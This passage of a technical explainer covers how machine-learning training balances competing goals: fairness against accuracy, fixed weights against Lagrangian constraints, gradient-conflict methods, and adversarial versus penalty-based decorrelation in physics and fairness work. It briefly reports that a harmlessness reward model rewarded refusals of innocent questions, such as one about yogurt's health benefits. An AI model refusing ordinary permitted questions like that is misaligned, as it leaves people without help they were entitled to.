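As with the film ratings, the first reductions in covariance sacrifice little accuracy. Halving the covariance loses only a quarter as much accuracy as removing it. The loss from removing it, 0.36, is the square of the correlation, which is the share of the variation in y that a linear prediction from z can explain. In general, zero covariance rules out only linear dependence, but if y and z are jointly normal, it makes this prediction independent of z.

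If the model had to estimate y from noisy inputs that included z, independence would still add 0.36 to the error from the noise. Hiding z from the model increases the error that independence adds, because the model needs z to cancel the dependence, as in Zhang and colleagues' simulation. If y and z are jointly normal and the model sees only y, the best it can do while staying independent of z is to predict the average for everyone, which has an error of 1.

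### Costs when base rates are equal

Fairness can reduce accuracy even when Zhao and Gordon's bound is zero. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with exam scores. Half of each group is qualified, and the aim is equal opportunity among qualified people. In the privileged group, unqualified people average 0 and qualified people average 4. In the other group, the averages are 1 and 4. Scores have a standard deviation of 1 around each average, so the exam is worse at distinguishing qualified from unqualified people in the second group.

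The most accurate cutoffs are 2 for the privileged group and 2.5 for the other. With these cutoffs, 2.3% of qualified people in the first group fail, compared with 6.7% in the second. Lowering the second cutoff to 2 makes these rates equal, but more unqualified people pass, and the second group's overall error rises from 6.7% to 9.1%.

Better information reduces the accuracy lost to the second goal. Dutta and colleagues add a second measurement for the disadvantaged group, on which unqualified people average 1 and qualified people average 2. With both measurements, the group's error under equal opportunity falls from 9.1% to 7.3%. An extra measurement helps only if it adds information about qualification that the existing data lacks.

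Dutta and colleagues also prove that one can always construct "ideal" data on which the fair classifier is the most accurate one. In this example, if unqualified people in the second group would average 0 on an unbiased exam, a cutoff of 2 is both fair and optimal. But many different versions of the data would satisfy the proof, and it does not establish that any of them describes the real applicants.

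### Cases where the cost nearly disappears

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) looked for the trade-off in four public policy problems. One model chose 500 people in a Kansas county for mental health outreach, to keep them from returning to jail. Others selected apartment buildings in San Jose for safety inspections, students in El Salvador at risk of dropping out, and school fundraising appeals that were likely to fail.

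Fairness here meant equal recall, so the list should include the same share of those in need from each group. Before correction, recall in the jail project was 50% higher for white people than for others, and the disparity among students was as large as 250%. The team then set a separate threshold for each group and kept the list the same length. Recall became much more equal, and precision, the share of people on the list who were in need, changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four problems.

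Rodolfa and colleagues suggest two reasons why the loss of accuracy was small. The lists were short, so the people just above and just below the threshold had similarly high risks, and swapping them barely changed accuracy. The data also seems to have been about equally informative for each group, unlike Dutta and colleagues' exam. A programme with room for many more people, or with much poorer data on one group, could lose more accuracy. The result doesn't contradict Zhao and Gordon, because a perfect model has equal recall for every group even when base rates differ.

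Another way to avoid a trade-off is to start with a model that is far from the frontier. In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) studied US property taxes using 26 million home sales. Assessors with little data tend to value houses too close to the local average. To use invented numbers, they might value a $100,000 house at $150,000 and a $500,000 house at $450,000. At a tax rate of 1%, the owner of the cheaper house would pay 1.5% of its true value, and the owner of the more expensive one would pay 0.9%.

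Smith and colleagues compared models that used three property characteristics with models that used all the available ones. Using all of them changed both accuracy and fairness significantly in 908 counties, and improved both in 907. Adding census data on neighbourhoods to existing assessments changed both significantly in 238 counties. Both improved in 229 of these, and the other nine had a trade-off.

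In this setting, fairness means taxing every house in proportion to its price, so a perfectly accurate model is also perfectly fair. But more accuracy doesn't guarantee more fairness, because owners of expensive houses appeal more often, and their successful appeals can correct real errors while making the tax less fair overall. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that trade-offs may be more common where assessors are already close to the frontier.

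### When the labels are biased

Another objection is that the measured trade-off can come from errors in the records used to score accuracy. Suppose that half of each group is qualified, but past decision-makers wrongly recorded 30% of the second group as unqualified, so the records show base rates of 50% and 20%. A model that approves everyone who is qualified and no one else makes no mistakes, but scoring it against the records gives the 30 points of error that Zhao and Gordon's theorem requires, all in the second group. A model that copies the records gets a perfect score even though it wrongly rejects 30% of the second group.

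Wick, Panda and Tristan, in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), tested this argument with simulations. One of their datasets was COMPAS, which records whether criminal defendants in Florida reoffended within two years. They treated the reoffending labels as correct, made biased copies, and trained classifiers on the copies. The fairer classifiers were less accurate when tested on biased labels, which is the usual trade-off, but more accurate when tested on the original labels.

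This reversal depends on the true labels being independent of group, and Wick and colleagues had to remove some COMPAS records to make that true. When they left the difference between groups in the data, fairness reduced accuracy even on the original labels when the added bias was small, and improved it only when the bias was large enough. They say their findings don't make the earlier theory wrong. The NeurIPS reviewers accepted the paper for its ideas but found the experimental validation lacking.

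*ABCFair* (2024) later tested the claim on real labels, using a school performance dataset that has both a biased and a less biased label for each student. Fairness methods trained on the biased labels lost accuracy when tested on those labels but gained it when tested on the less biased ones. The methods with the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the less biased ones, so a conventional benchmark could lead someone to choose the wrong method. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, but it comes from one dataset.

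Most datasets have no second set of labels. In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) tried to construct one for 83,808 mortgage applications in Wisconsin, where lenders approved 67.9% of white applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. They adjusted the data to approximate a world in which race has no effect on approval, either directly or through factors such as debt. As they increased a fairness penalty, their model ranked applications slightly less accurately on the real test data and slightly more accurately on the adjusted data.

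The adjustment removes the difference between the groups whatever its cause, so the second result isn't evidence that the difference came from bias. Leininger and colleagues justify equal base rates on normative grounds, assuming that the real differences come entirely from historical discrimination and flawed data collection. The adjusted data is the right test for someone who accepts that premise, but if part of the difference reflects real ability to repay, some of the measured loss of accuracy is real.

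The mortgage records aren't enough to settle the question, because they show whether a lender approved the loan, not whether the borrower repaid it. Repayment data would help, but only for applicants who received a loan.

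## How is the balance between the two targets set?

The simplest way to set the balance is to train several models, each with a different fixed weighting of the two targets, and keep the one whose trade-off the team prefers. This is harder when a law or contract sets a limit, such as an approval gap of at most 5 percentage points, because the team then has to search for a weighting that meets it.

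Ramirez and colleagues, who favour constraints for limits of this kind, show that in some problems no weight leads to the right model, and in others finding a suitable weight takes many training runs. A fixed weight also makes it easier to relax a limit without anyone noticing, because lowering the weight looks like routine tuning.

### An answer that no weight can reach

Ramirez and colleagues illustrate the first failure with a problem that has a single adjustable number x, between 0 and π/2:

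make cos x as small as possible, subject to sin x ≤ ε

Here cos x stands for the main loss and sin x for something like unfairness. As x grows, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the best x is the one where sin x reaches its limit, ε. For ε = 0.5, that is x = π/6, where cos x is about 0.87.

With a fixed weight c, the problem becomes minimising cos x + c sin x. This sum equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. Between those points its second derivative, −(cos x + c sin x), is negative, so its graph is an arch. The lowest point is therefore always at one of the ends, and no weight gives π/6. If c is less than 1, training ends at x = π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. If c is more than 1, training ends at x = 0, which meets the limit easily but has the worst possible main loss. If c equals 1, the two ends tie.

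With a weight of 0.58, the slopes of the two terms cancel at π/6. But π/6 is then the maximum of the sum, which is 1.15 there, 1 at one end and 0.58 at the other. Training minimizes the sum, so it moves away from π/6, the correct answer.

The reason is the shape of the Pareto frontier. Plotted with cos x on one axis and sin x on the other, the possible trade-offs form a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Both quantities should be small, so the ideal point is the origin. All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and minimising the sum means sliding that line toward the origin while it still touches the curve. In the film example, the frontier curves toward the origin, so the last point of contact can be anywhere along it, depending on the weight. The quarter circle bulges away from the origin, so the last point of contact is always an end.

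This failure matters less if the limit only has to hold on average. Choosing x = 0 half the time and x = π/2 the other half gives an average of 0.5 for both quantities, which meets the limit with a main loss lower than 0.87. But few lenders would want to choose at random which of two models to use for each applicant. Finding out whether a real network's frontier bulges near the limit is also hard, because it would require solving the constrained problem first.

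### Searching for a weight

Even when a suitable weight exists, finding it can be slow. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits while using at most 50% of its connections. To land within one percentage point of that limit, they started with one weight that was too low and one too high, then repeatedly tried a value in between.

| Run | Weight | Connections in use |
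|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

The search took seven runs, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the second run was already well within the limit and all seven networks classified more than 99.9% of the training images correctly. Using fewer connections than the limit allowed did not noticeably hurt performance on this task.

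In another experiment, overshooting did reduce accuracy. The model had to sort 400 points into two classes, with an average predicted probability of at least 70% for class 0. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 weights from 0 to 100. The 14 smallest gave an average of 54% or less, and the six largest gave 75% or more. A weight of 2.15 came closest to 70% and met the requirement, with an accuracy of 74%. A method that adjusted the weight during training gave an average of 70% and an accuracy of 84%.

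Each weight in the grid was about twice the one before, and Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer grid might well contain a weight that works. That weight would probably be close to 1.83, the value at which their adjustable weight settled, but nobody knew that value before training.

### The Lagrangian method

That adjustable weight comes from the Lagrangian method, which starts from the limit ε instead of a weight:

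min over the model, max over λ ≥ 0, of main loss + λ × (second measure − ε)

The second measure is whatever the limit applies to, such as the approval gap. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Measure how far the model is above or below the limit.
2. Multiply that difference by a step size and add it to λ. If the result is negative, set λ to zero.
3. Take an ordinary training step on the main loss plus the new λ times the second measure.

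The weight λ therefore rises while the model breaks the limit. When the model is within the limit, λ falls and training can focus on the main target. λ usually starts at zero. If its step size is zero, λ keeps its starting value, so a fixed weight is a special case of the same algorithm.

In the film example, viewers average 7 and critics average 5. Suppose the prediction must stay within 1 point of the critics' average, so the squared distance is at most 1. The best prediction is then 6. The table shows what happens with a step size of 0.4, assuming for simple arithmetic that the model trains fully at each weight.

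| Round | λ | Prediction | Squared distance from critics | Change to λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.00 | 4.00 | +1.20 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 5.91 | 0.83 | −0.07 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 5.94 | 0.88 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 1.08 | 5.96 | 0.92 | −0.03 |
| Eventually | 1.00 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The first prediction is far outside the limit, so λ jumps to 1.20. That is slightly too high, and λ then gradually falls to 1 as the prediction approaches 6.

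Someone still has to choose the step size, but a poor choice only makes the search less efficient, whereas a poor fixed weight changes the training objective. In the experiment with two classes, training reached the target with 15 of 20 step sizes. The other five were too small for λ to grow enough before training ended. The extra updates added about 5% to the training time in that experiment and less than 2% in the digit experiment. If λ never stops growing, the limit may be impossible to meet.

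The plain Lagrangian method also fails on the cosine problem, because the loss is still an arch for every value of λ and x keeps sliding off the top. Depending on the limit, training either oscillates around the answer or gets stuck at an end. Ramirez and colleagues solved this by damping the weight with a PI (proportional–integral) controller, a standard engineering tool. The plain method adds up past violations, while the controller also responds to the size of the current one, so the weight starts to drop as soon as the violation shrinks.

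The damping has the same effect as adding a squared penalty, (k/2)(sin x − ε)², to the loss. With ε = 0.5 and the right λ, any k above about 1.5 turns the local maximum at x = π/6 into a local minimum. With enough damping, the method found the correct answer at every limit that Ramirez and colleagues tried.

They acknowledge several drawbacks. Some goals have no natural threshold, so a hard limit would be more precise than the problem justifies. Large networks train on small batches of data, which give only a noisy estimate of how far the model exceeds the limit, so the weight may fluctuate instead of settling. Damping reduces the fluctuation but adds settings to tune. Finally, a model that meets a limit on its training data can break it on new data. For example, an approval gap of 5 points in training doesn't guarantee the same gap among next year's applicants. Penalties have the same weakness,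 but a stated limit may give people too much confidence.

### Adjusting conflicting gradients

Other methods change how each training step combines the goals, without setting an explicit limit. Researchers developed them for networks that learn several tasks at once, where a step that helps one task may harm another.

Suppose the gradient of the main loss is (1, 0) and the gradient of the second loss is (−1, 2). Their sum is (0, 2). A step opposite to this sum lowers the second loss at a rate of 4 but leaves the main loss unchanged. When two gradients conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative, PCGrad removes from each the part that points against the other. The main gradient becomes (0.8, 0.4), the second becomes (0, 2), and their sum is (0.8, 2.4). The step now lowers the main loss at a rate of 0.8 and the second loss still at a rate of 4. Zhang and colleagues' projection for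 adversaries is similar, but it changes only the main gradient and applies whether or not the two conflict.

The new step equals 2 times the main gradient plus 1.2 times the second, so a weighted sum with those weights would produce the same step. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) proves that PCGrad always amounts to a weighted sum whose weights change during training. Another method, MGDA, uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients as its step. In this example the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the step, (0.5, 0.5), lowers both losses at the same rate.

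If these methods only change the weights, well-chosen fixed weights might do just as well. In 2022, Kurin and colleagues tested the simplest choice, giving every task the same weight, with ordinary precautions against overfitting such as stopping training early. No specialised method was consistently better than this on image recognition or simulated robot tasks. Even drawing new weights at random at every step worked about as well on the image tasks, which suggests that careful treatment of conflicts was not the reason the specialised methods worked.

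Training with the simple sum was also much faster. On a dataset of celebrity faces with 40 attributes to predict, PCGrad was about 35 times slower. On 50 robot tasks, a run took about 15 hours with the simple sum and more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, also tuned the weights. They trained models to translate from English into French and one other language, testing nine weightings at each of six learning rates, for 54 training runs per language pair. When the other language was Chinese or German, the results of every specialised method fell on the same curve as those of the weighted sums.

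Romanian was different because it had only 610,000 training examples, compared with 41 million for French. A weighting of roughly 30 to 70 gave the best test results in both languages at once. The specialised methods stayed close to equal weights and did worse.

Xin and colleagues also found that the extra computing was better used to train a deeper network. Calculating a separate gradient for each language cut the training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. A network four times as deep, trained with a simple weighted sum, ran at about the same speed and improved the whole trade-off curve.

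The two research groups disagree about equal weights. On a dataset of street scenes, where one loss was about ten times as large as the other, Kurin and colleagues found equal weights good enough, while most of Xin and colleagues' best models gave the larger loss a weight below 0.2. Both groups attribute many earlier claims of progress to poorly tuned baselines. On the celebrity faces, published error rates for a single method, MGDA, ranged from 8.3% to 10.8%, and Xin and colleagues found that the learning rate and similar settings mattered far more than the choice of method.

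These results cover only ordinary tasks, with no fairness penalties or adversaries that predict an attribute. They also don't resolve Ramirez and colleagues' complaint about tuning. A weighted sum may match the more complicated methods, but Xin and colleagues needed 54 runs to trace each curve, and they call that kind of search prohibitively expensive.

### Letting an adversary choose the weights

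In the Lagrangian method, the update to λ works against the model, since it increases the loss whenever the model breaks a limit. An adversary can also set the weights when there is no limit. It receives only the model's results on each goal, unlike an adversary that predicts a customer's gender. It then moves weight to the goals with the worst results.

Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration*, treat the balance as a game between two players. The first chooses the model and the second puts more weight on the goals with larger losses, so the first has to make the largest loss as small as possible. A common rule for the second player multiplies each weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size, and then rescales the weights to add up to one. With equal starting weights, η = 1 and losses of 0.5 and 0.1, the new weights are 0.60 and 0.40.

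Optimizing for the worst case still requires a choice between the two goals, because the result depends on how each loss is scaled. In the film example, a prediction of 6 minimizes the larger excess error, with both errors equal to 1. Multiplying the critics' error by 4 would move the best prediction to 5.67.

An adversary also protects only the goals it is given. Kaur, Gibbs and Jordan (2026), in *Locally Adaptive Multi-Objective Learning*, used one to correct existing forecasts of high electricity demand so that they would not be systematically too high or too low in any temperature range. Correcting only for those biases made the forecasts less accurate than the originals. Adding accuracy as a goal made them at least as accurate as the originals, while the biases stayed close to zero. Leaving out accuracy also led to much larger prediction errors on records of criminal defendants. Their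 guarantee assumes that a single prediction can be best for every goal, so it doesn't cover goals that conflict, such as accuracy and demographic parity.

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, deal with goals that do conflict. They train a language model to follow a trade-off stated in its prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." Each goal has a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, and the total reward is the weighted sum of the scores. (Two rewards can also be multiplied.) It is hard to decide which weightings to train on, because a fixed mix of weightings may give the model too little practice on the hard ones, which aren't known in advance.

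Their method, MAESTRO, uses an adversary to choose the mix. Each round works as follows:

1. The computer draws weightings for eight prompts from the current distribution, and the model's responses receive scores.
2. The adversary shifts the distribution toward weightings with low weighted scores.
3. The computer draws weightings for 64 prompts from the new distribution, and reinforcement learning updates the model using its responses.

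The adversary controls a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random weights for the goals, adding up to 100%. It can make the distribution favour balanced weightings, extreme ones, or one goal over another. Training only on the worst weighting would make the target jump whenever a different weighting became the worst. The adversary uses each response's approximate rank in its batch instead of its raw score, so that a reward model with large scores doesn't dominate.

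Lee and colleagues tested MAESTRO on Llama 2 7B, a 2023 language model, using questions from the BeaverTails safety dataset and 11 weightings of harmlessness and helpfulness. MAESTRO's weighted score at its worst weighting was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the best of four competing methods. It trained in 9 GPU-hours, while training a separate model for each weighting took 102.

The competing methods differ from MAESTRO in several ways, so those results don't show how much the adversary contributed. A more direct test replaced the adversary with three fixed distributions and changed nothing else. On another dataset, the adversary's advantage was modest for harmlessness and helpfulness, and much larger for humour and helpfulness. Of the three fixed distributions, the one that favoured balanced weightings did best on the first pair of goals and worst on the second, which supports the argument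 that the right mix is hard to guess.

Lee and colleagues also measured how strongly the goals conflict. They took responses from the model before reinforcement learning and counted how often two reward models ranked a pair of responses in the same order. Unrelated scores would agree about 50% of the time.

| Goals | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26% |
| Humour and helpfulness | 36% to 38% |
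| Summary quality and faithfulness to the original text | 44% |

At 26%, the more helpful of two responses usually scores lower on harmlessness, so the weighting makes a large difference. At 44%, the scores are almost unrelated and there is little to trade off. MAESTRO had no clear advantage on the summaries, and at its worst weighting it scored below the best competitor. When the team switched to another reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO produced nearly identical summaries at every weighting.

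The percentages describe particular reward models, which measure the goals imperfectly. The harmlessness model gave high scores to refusals of innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. This may make harmlessness and helpfulness look more opposed than they are.

### Choosing the trade-off after training

With MAESTRO, a user can change the trade-off by editing the prompt, and this also works to some extent for goals not used in training. A model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness could cover most of the range between humour and helpfulness when the prompt named those goals instead. Its responses varied four to five times as much as the original model's did with the same prompts.

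A classifier usually has no prompt, but Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Debias Once*, found a way to make its trade-off adjustable. They train two complete sets of parameters, one for accuracy and one for fairness, and the user blends them:

parameters = (1 − α) × accuracy set + α × fairness set

For each batch of training data, the computer picks a random α between 0 and 1 and uses it to blend two sets of weights into one model. It then adjusts both sets to lower that model's main loss plus α times the gap between the two groups' average predictions. An extra term keeps the two sets from becoming too similar. After training, α = 0 favours accuracy and α = 1 favours fairness. Values in between also work because they were used in training.

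On census data and celebrity photos, one adjustable model offered about the same trade-offs as 20 models with different fixed weights, and sometimes better ones. It needs twice the memory and took 36% longer to train than a single ordinary model, averaged over four datasets. On a dataset about employment, it trained in 4.25 seconds, while 100 ordinary models at 3.53 seconds each would take 353. (The paper's text gives 3.53 and 425 seconds, apparently because it swaps the two training times.)

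Trying a new value of α doesn't require another training run. A lender that limits the approval gap to 5 points could measure the gap at 100 values of α on held-out applications, then choose the smallest α that meets the limit. If the gap were still too large at α = 1, the lender would have to retrain with a heavier penalty. Han and colleagues found that heavier penalties made the predictions fairer but less accurate.

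## Does an adversary do better than a plain penalty?

When researchers have tried both on the same task, a penalty has usually done about as well as a well-tuned adversary and has been much easier to train. The comparison is cleanest in particle physics, because the second signal there is often a single number, the mass of a jet.

Physicists look for unknown heavy particles by counting how many jets have each mass. Ordinary jets form a smooth curve, while jets from a new particle form a bump near that particle's mass. A classifier that discards most ordinary jets makes a real bump easier to see, but it can also create a false one. If the particle the classifier was trained to recognise has a mass of 80 GeV (GeV is the usual unit for particle masses), it will tend to pass ordinary jets with masses near 80 GeV.

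Hiding the mass from the classifier doesn't stop it from favoring jets near the target particle's mass. In *Mass Agnostic Jet Taggers*, Bradshaw, Mishra and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 11 measures of how energy is spread inside a jet. The ordinary jets that the network passed still clustered around the mass of the particle it was trained to detect.

Shimmin, Sadowski and colleagues (2017), in *Decorrelated Jet Substructure Tagging using Adversarial Neural Networks*, added an adversary that predicted a jet's mass from the classifier's score. They divided the ordinary jets into ten mass ranges with equal numbers of jets, and the adversary predicted which range each jet was in. To help it keep up with the changing classifier, they gave it a head start of 100 updates and a learning rate 1,000 times the classifier's. The score then depended much less on mass, although some dependence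 remained.

### Distance correlation

Kasieczka and Shih replaced the adversary with a formula in *DisCo Fever* (2020). Ordinary correlation wouldn't work, because it only measures how well a straight line fits. Suppose ordinary jets have masses of 60, 80 and 100 GeV, equally often, and the classifier scores them 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. The correlation between mass and score is zero, because the score rises and then falls by the same amount. But a threshold of 0.5 would pass only the 80 GeV jets, creating the kind of false bump physicists want to avoid.

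*Distance correlation* detects this dependence by comparing jets with each other. Take three jets at random. Let m and s be the mass and score of the first, m′ and s′ those of the second, and s″ the score of the third. The squared distance covariance is

dCov² = mean(|m − m′| × |s − s′|) + mean|m − m′| × mean|s − s′| − 2 × mean(|m − m′| × |s − s″|)

If mass and score are independent, knowing the gap in mass doesn't help predict the gap in score. Each of the three averages then equals the same number A, and the total is A + A − 2A = 0. Conversely, the total is zero only if mass and score are independent. In the example, the total is 5.333 + 4.741 − 8.889 = 1.185.

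That number depends on the units of mass. Dividing it by the distance covariance of the mass with itself, and by that of the score with itself, gives the squared distance correlation, dCorr², which is always between 0 and 1. Here it is 0.32. The loss is then

total loss = classification loss + λ × dCorr²(mass, score)

Kasieczka and Shih calculate the penalty on ordinary jets only, since only their mass curve has to stay smooth.

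The penalty is never negative, so the total loss can't fall below zero. Adversarial training instead subtracts the adversary's loss, which has no upper limit, and Kasieczka and Shih warn that the total can fall without limit and give a meaningless result.

### The same task with both methods

For their comparison, Kasieczka and Shih recreated a 2018 study by ATLAS, one of the experiments at the Large Hadron Collider. Each method had to separate simulated W jets from ordinary ones. They set the threshold so that half of the W jets passed, then measured rejection and distortion. *Rejection* is the number of ordinary jets for each one that passes, so a rejection of 50 means that 2% get through. *Distortion* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the mass distributions of all ordinary jets and of those that pass. They tried penalty weights from 0 to 600 and trained six networks at each weight,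 with different random seeds.

At the same level of distortion, the penalty and the adversary achieved about the same rejection, both with a small network that used calculated properties of each jet and with a more powerful one that analysed images of jets. The two methods also performed similarly at recognising jets from top quarks.

The main difference was that the adversary took more effort. The penalty added one setting, λ. The adversary was a second network that described the possible masses with a mixture of 20 bell curves, and the small network's training had three phases: 200 passes through the data for the classifier alone, 20 for the adversary alone, and 200 for both. Kasieczka and Shih also had to set the learning rates for each phase, and they found all these values by hand. The penalty's one practical requirement was large batches of 2,048 jets, which made training more stable.

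Kasieczka and Shih's results for the older methods closely matched those of ATLAS, so a poorly tuned adversary is unlikely to explain their findings, even though they were testing their own method.

### Training time and simple reweighting

Bradshaw and colleagues estimated that an adversary takes 10 to 100 times as long to train as other methods. They updated the classifier in a few small steps, then trained the adversary for many passes to catch up. They compared the adversary with *planing*, a simple reweighting method that changes only how much each training example counts.

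Planing gives each jet a weight inversely proportional to the number of jets of its type with a similar mass. If there are 8,000 ordinary jets between 60 and 70 GeV and 2,000 between 100 and 110, each heavier jet counts four times as much as each lighter one. With these weights, ordinary jets and signal jets are both spread evenly over all masses, so mass alone no longer helps the classifier tell them apart.

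The table gives the results for jets from a particle that decays into two quarks. Rejection is measured at the threshold that keeps half of the signal jets.

| Method | Training time | Rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7 minutes | 15 |
| Planing | 7 minutes | about 5 |
| Adversary | 13.7 hours | about 10 |

Adversarial training took about 120 times as long as ordinary training, even though it ran on graphics processors and the other methods didn't. But when Bradshaw and colleagues compared the methods at the same high rejection, the adversary distorted the masses least. Planing came close, but it needed a stricter threshold, which lost more of the signal. For particles that decay into three or four quarks, the two methods had nearly identical trade-offs between rejection and distortion.

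Planing also did well in Kasieczka and Shih's comparison, where its result lay on the distance correlation penalty's trade-off curve. However, planing has no λ, so it offers only one trade-off, and a physicist who needs less distortion has to use another method. It also doesn't guarantee that the classifier's score is independent of mass. The weights even out the masses, but a jet's other properties can still reveal its mass, and the classifier may use them.

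### What physicists use now

CMS, another experiment at the same collider, used an adversarially trained classifier in several searches, according to *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in Lorentz-boosted topologies in proton-proton collisions* (2025). *Particle transformers for identifying Lorentz-boosted Higgs bosons* (CMS Collaboration, 2026) describes the classifier's successor, which has no adversary and was trained on simulated Higgs-like particles with masses from 15 to 250 GeV, sampled so that all types of jet have similar mass distributions. The new classifier distorted the masses less, and its rejection of ordinary jets was up to ten times as high.

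This comparison doesn't isolate the adversary's effect, because the new classifier also has a more modern design and more than four times as many parameters. The training data also limits where the classifier works. For particles heavier than 250 GeV, the share of signal jets it found was only about a third as large.

Albrecht, Bertolin and colleagues (2026) chose between two penalties in *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes*. LHCb, a third experiment, looks for particles that contain a b quark and uses a classifier to decide which collisions to record. Physicists use the recordings to study how these particles decay over time, so among long-lived particles, the chance of being recorded shouldn't depend on lifetime.

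When the classifier examined pairs of particle tracks without a penalty, that chance fell by about 2.5 percentage points for each extra picosecond of lifetime. Distance correlation reduced the drop to 1.3 points, and the other penalty, *moment decomposition*, reduced it to 1.1. Albrecht and colleagues prefer moment decomposition because it reduced the drop more, particularly when the classifier examined three tracks at a time, but the differences between the two penalties are within the margin of error. With moment decomposition, the classifier also kept more of the particles with intermediate lifetimes.

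Moment decomposition sorts the candidates into ranges of lifetime and measures the share of scores in each range that falls below a given value. LHCb's version lets this share follow a simple curve across the ranges and penalises only departures from the curve, whereas full independence would require the same share in every range. The classifier should reject very short-lived candidates because they are mostly background, and a penalty on every kind of dependence would discourage that. Distance correlation is such a penalty, which may be why it lost more of the candidates with intermediate lifetimes.

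### HSIC

Fairness researchers often use a close relative of distance correlation, the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC). It works with similarities instead of distances. A function called a *kernel* gives each pair of predictions p and p′ a similarity, such as

k(p, p′) = exp(−(p − p′)² / 2σ²)

This Gaussian kernel is 1 for identical predictions and close to 0 for very different ones, and σ sets how quickly it falls. A second kernel, l, does the same for the protected attribute a. The formula has the same three parts as before:

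HSIC = mean(k(p, p′) × l(a, a′)) + mean k(p, p′) × mean l(a, a′) − 2 × mean(k(p, p′) × l(a, a″))

With Gaussian kernels, HSIC is zero only if the predictions are independent of the attribute. A penalty on the approval gap is weaker, because two groups can have the same average prediction but very different distributions.

Whether HSIC detects nonlinear dependence depends on the kernel. A linear kernel, which multiplies the two values, reduces HSIC to the squared covariance, which is zero for the three jet masses above. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) used the linear kernel in one of its comparisons and acknowledges that it misses nonlinear dependence. A Gaussian kernel would detect it but has to compare every pair of people, which for a dataset of 40,000 people means a table of 1.6 billion entries. Working in small batches makes this feasible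 but adds another approximation to tune.

There are many other penalties. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* lists five and proposes a sixth, which measures the angle between two groups' distributions to reduce the effect of differences in scale. A penalty avoids the trouble of training a second network, but someone still has to decide which differences between groups should count.

### The fairness benchmark

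The fairness benchmark by Han and colleagues is the broadest comparison of penalties and adversaries. They tested both on 14 tabular and image datasets and reported each result relative to a model with no fairness term.

HSIC had the best overall trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Its advantage was clearest on tabular data such as census records, while both its accuracy and its fairness were relatively worse on images. Raising the weight reliably made predictions fairer with most penalties, but not with adversarial debiasing.

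The benchmark is better evidence about typical use than about what an adversary can achieve. Han and colleagues used the same basic training schedule for every method, but Zhang and colleagues had to design a special schedule to make their adversary work. A team without time to experiment still benefits from a penalty that performs well with standard settings.

Penalties weren't always controllable either. When Han and colleagues trained models to recognise toxic comments, changing the penalty weights had no effect on demographic parity. They also found that some popular datasets are poor tests of any fairness method. There was almost nothing to correct in one dataset, used to predict whether people have moved house, because a model with no fairness term had a gap of only 0.2 percentage points between women and men.

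### Where an adversary has the advantage

An adversary is most useful for goals that have no good formula, such as making bug fixes look human. The distance correlation and HSIC penalties both need a sensible way to compare two outputs. Masses or prices are easy to compare by subtraction. For two bug fixes, one could count the characters that differ, but renaming a variable changes many characters and may barely affect whether a patch looks human.

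Mixed data types are a weaker reason to choose an adversary. Many older penalties only work with categories, but *DISCO* (2025), which penalizes a form of distance correlation for conditional independence, points out that this penalty and some relatives of HSIC can handle any type of target and attribute, as adversaries can.

Both approaches can miss a disparity that appears only when attributes are combined. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of young men, young women, older men and older women, and approves only the young men and older women. Approval rates are 50% for each gender and 50% for each age group, so separate penalties for gender and age would both be zero. An adversary that guesses gender and age separately would do no better than chance, so it would have to guess the combination to detect the disparity. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) gives a mathematical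 example of the same pattern and extends the distance covariance penalty to detect it.

Careful tuning can also make an adversary reliable. *When Popularity Fails* used ordinary tuning on held-out data to find the very small weight that kept the recommender stable. At that weight, the measure of demographic parity roughly doubled.

*Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) applies penalties to a network's representation instead of its final prediction. On the Adult census data, a separate classifier could then identify the protected attribute 67.8% of the time, barely above the random baseline of 67.5%, compared with 88.8% for an older adversarial method. The penalised model was also more accurate on the main task, at 85.0% against 83.1%. But the penalties worked best when the representation contained very few numbers, which suggests they may be less effective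 on large representations.

An adversary did better than a penalty on a large representation in *Adversarial Dependence Minimization* (2025). The paper tried to make the numbers in an image network's representation independent of each other, so that they wouldn't repeat the same information. Adversarial training reached a much lower distance correlation than a penalty on linear correlation did. However, a linear penalty doesn't capture the curved relationships that distance correlation measures, so the comparison favored the adversary. A penalty on distance correlation itself would have been a stronger baseline.

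## Could the same balance be reached after training?

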